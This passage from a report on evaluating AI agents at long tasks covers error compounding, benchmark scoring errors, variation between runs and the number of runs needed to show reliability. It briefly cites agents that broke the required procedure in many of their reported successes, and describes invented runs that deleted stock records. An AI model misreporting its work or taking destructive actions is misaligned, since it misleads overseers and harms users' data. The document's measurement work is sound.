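Here the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual near zero means the errors on separate stages are enough to explain the result. A negative residual means the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it repairs earlier mistakes.

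The estimate is imprecise when successes are rare. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula would only place the shortfall between 1.7-fold and 10-fold.

The prediction also depends on how testers set up the stages. Testers who start an agent at stage three show it how to divide the task, and they may give it more time in total than in a full run. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend equal budgets and several ways of dividing each task. They found no published study that follows their whole procedure.

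### Experiments that separate the explanations

Testers can't identify the cause of a residual from the residual alone, so they have to change one thing at a time. These would be the main comparisons for the billing migration.

| Change | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Translate files separately, then in one run | The full run succeeds as often as predicted | Constant error rate |
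| Translate files separately, then in one run | The full run succeeds less often | Falling accuracy or a missing skill |
| Replace the agent's earlier work with correct work | Later files improve | Falling accuracy, caused by its own errors |
| Give a fresh context and accurate summary halfway | The second half improves | Falling accuracy, caused by accumulated text |
| Add files of equal difficulty | Success per file stays the same | Constant error rate |
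| Make equally difficult files depend on one another | Success per file falls | Spreading errors or a missing skill |
| Delay test results | Success falls | Spreading errors or poor self-checking |
| Add long tasks to one copy's training, with equal computation | That copy improves on long tasks | Lack of training |

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes several of these comparisons. It uses 100 chains of real bugs whose fixes affect overlapping code, and nearly all the chains contain three bugs. Seven models worked on them under three conditions. In the first, the code already contained correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the second, it contained the agent's own fixes, but the agent started each bug with an empty context. In the third, the code again contained the agent's own fixes, and the agent kept its record of the earlier work.

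When the earlier fixes were correct, the models fixed 58.9% of bugs and did slightly better on the third bug than on the first, so the later bugs were not harder. When the models worked from their own earlier fixes, they fixed 36.5%, and GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 62.5% on the first bug to 28.2% on the third. Keeping the record of earlier work made almost no difference (36.9%), which suggests that the drop came from flaws in the code rather than from the accumulated text. The most common problem was an earlier fix that left out changes a later one needed.

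However, the share of chains in which every fix worked barely changed, at 20.0% with correct earlier fixes and 17.0% with the agents' own, a residual of only 0.16. These results are compatible because an agent that completes a chain has passed every earlier test and so has few errors to inherit. Most incomplete chains result from failures on separate bugs, but inherited errors explain why an agent that has failed once fixes so few of the remaining bugs. Inherited errors matter most to a customer who can use part of the work.

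Jin and colleagues attribute 48% of failures on later bugs to the chain, because in those cases the same model fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. That figure is probably too high, since a model that fixes a bug once may fail on an identical second attempt. The test's three bugs are also far fewer than a month of work would contain.

Some tests remove errors inherited from earlier steps. *EvoArena* (2026) replaces the agent's code with a reference version after every step, so it measures how well the agent adapts to a changing program but not how far its mistakes spread. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) compares separate tasks with continuous work on one program. According to Peng and colleagues, agents score about 80% or more on the separate tasks, while the best score for continuous work is 38%. This gap may arise partly because the chance of failure compounds across dependent tasks,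 but nobody has yet checked this by multiplying the separate results along each chain.

Testers who want to know whether a fresh context helps should choose at random which runs get one. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of 20 software projects that take agents hours, none of the 71 runs that used compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused those failures, or agents already in trouble may have run longer and filled their context windows.

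To vary length while keeping difficulty fixed, testers can choose steps that the agent does equally well in isolation. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred separate renaming jobs with a change that must be made first in a program's data format, then in its storage, then in its interface. The renaming is more work, but the change has more steps that depend on earlier ones. If an agent does the renaming as well as predicted but does much worse than predicted on the dependent steps, the number of steps isn't the problem.

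To test the effect of delayed feedback separately, an agent could translate the same 100 files with the same tests, but see the results after every file in some runs and only after the last file in others. Performance will inevitably drop somewhat with the delay, because a mistake in the third file can affect dozens more before anyone reports it. A group of engineers should therefore do the task under both schedules for comparison. If the delay hurt the agent much more than the engineers because they wrote their own checks, the agent would be worse at checking its own work, a weakness that frequent feedback normally hides.

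### What to record

A test that records only whether the final result passed gives one piece of information for many hours of work. Testers can learn more by recording which stages the agent completed, when it made its first irreversible error and which errors it repaired. The timing of first irreversible errors lets them check directly whether the hazard rate changes during a task. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 36 long research tasks, measuring how agents define the problem, carry out the work and respond to results.

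Records of failed runs can also show whether the agent had a chance to recover. In the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, 72% of the records contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In the others, it would have failed mostly because the agent would have repeated the same bad plan. A language model made these judgements, so the percentages are approximate. A plain text search also found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent, and the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

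A test's record should include human interventions and retries because both can turn a failure into a success. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts attempts separately from the rounds of interaction allowed in each, which is useful because trying again is different from working for longer. The cost of each success should include the failed runs. If each run costs $20,000 and one in four succeeds, each success costs $80,000 on average.

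Test scores also need checking. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five tests in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* and found that 15.3% were not the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). One task required the agent to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. If the same share of failures were wrongly recorded for an agent that scored 60%, its true success rate would be about 66%. But the audit didn't cover recorded successes, some of which may also have been wrong.

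Other studies suggest that reported successes often fail a stricter standard. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that agents had broken the required procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) warns about scorers that check only the form of an answer or ask a language model to judge it, because neither method compares the answer with the truth.

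Scoring errors are especially misleading when they affect one kind of task more than another. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents had to decide whether to go ahead with an analysis or hold back. They did worse when holding back was the right choice, by 73 percentage points under automatic scoring but only 25 points under expert judgment of the reports. Scoring long tasks more harshly than short ones could exaggerate the effect of length in the same way.

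### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that can do a task may not do it reliably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The results for two of these agents follow.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
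| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of fixing each bug, it would fix 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% in all five. The real figures are much closer together because it nearly always fixes some bugs and almost never fixes others.

Success in at least one attempt is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good result, as with a mathematical proof that a program can check. A company that runs the same payroll job every month needs every run to succeed, so the right measure there is success in all attempts. Reports of either figure should give the number of attempts, because more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds and lower the chance that all do.

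Testers can use a larger set of runs to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed in all of three runs, and how likely it is to succeed in at least one. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten runs. Those ten can form 120 different groups of three, of which 20 contain only successes and four contain only failures. The estimated chance of succeeding in all three runs is therefore 17%, and the estimated chance of succeeding at least once is 97%.

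Bjarnason and colleagues also found that an agent's score on all 500 bugs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs. Setting the models to always choose the most likely token didn't remove the variation. A new agent that scores three points higher in a single run may therefore be no better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring variation in the agent's actions and costs as well as its results, since a job that costs $50 one day and $5,000 the next is hard to budget for.

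### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent is only 80% reliable. Its chance of succeeding 14 times in a row is 0.8^14, or 4.4%. Testers who see 14 independent successes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent is at least 80% reliable. Thirteen would not quite be enough, since 0.8^13 is 5.5%. For a required reliability p, the number of successes is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up.

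The last column shows how long people would take to do that many 40-hour tasks once each.

| Reliability to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Human time, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 560 hours |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 1,160 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 2,360 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 11,960 hours |

Timing one person on each of the 299 week-long tasks needed to show 99% reliability would thus take about six person-years. If each run cost as much as building Anthropic's C compiler, the agent's runs would cost about $6 million. Even 14 runs would cost $280,000, and an agent that is 90% reliable would pass all 14 only 23% of the time. If the scorer wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks.

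Fithian and Nguyen found that repeated attempts at the same METR task usually have the same result, so each repeat adds little information. Suppose testers run 20 tasks 15 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs give about as much information as 300/(1 + 14 × 0.5), or about 38, independent runs. With only 20 tasks, no number of repeats would raise that number above 40.

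Testing stages separately saves less work than it seems to. If a project has ten similar stages, each must succeed 99.9% of the time for the whole project to succeed 99% of the time. Showing that takes 2,995 successful stages in a row, which is as much work as 299 full projects. The testers would finish sooner because many stages could run at once, but they would have to assume that joining the stages causes no new failures.

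Testers can count errors that the agent repaired, which are more common than failed projects and can reveal a weakness after a few runs. They can also compare two agents on the same tasks, since showing that one is better often takes fewer runs than showing that either is 99% reliable. A company can start with work that people check anyway and give the agent more freedom as its record grows. None of these methods proves 99% reliability at week-long tasks, but they can limit the damage if the agent is less reliable than that.

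### Questions for a claim about long work

Suppose a company announces that its agent "worked autonomously for 30 hours" and rebuilt a warehouse's stock-control system. The company and its answers below are invented. A reader could ask these questions, in this order.

1. What does the 30 hours measure? The company replies that it is clock time, 11 hours of which the agent spent waiting for tests. It thinks an engineer would need three weeks. Only the three weeks can be compared with a time horizon, and that figure is a guess.
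2. Did the work succeed, and who checked? The system passed the company's tests for orders and deliveries, but there were no tests for returned goods. As *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out, a score is no evidence about the parts that nobody checked.
3. What did people and the harness contribute? An engineer divided the project into stages, wrote the tests and restarted the agent twice. The agent worked alone between those restarts, but it didn't plan the project.
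4. How many attempts were there? There were seven, and one succeeded. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.4% to 58%. If the company had made only one attempt, its success would show with 95% confidence only that the agent is at least 5% reliable.
5. How hard were the parts, and how much did they depend on one another? The project had ten stages, and most of them used the same database. This is better evidence of coherent work than 200 unrelated screens would be.
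6. What would the agent's results on the separate stages predict? It passed each stage about 85% of the time when it started from correct code, which predicts success in 0.85^10, or 20%, of full runs. One success in seven is consistent with that, so there is no sign of an extra weakness at long work, though seven runs could easily miss one.
7. What happened in the failed attempts, and what did they cost? Four stopped early and left usable code, but two deleted stock records. Each attempt cost $9,000, so the one success cost $63,000.
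8. How far does the result extend? All seven attempts were at the same project. To show 80% reliability across projects of this kind, the agent would have to complete 14 different ones without a failure.
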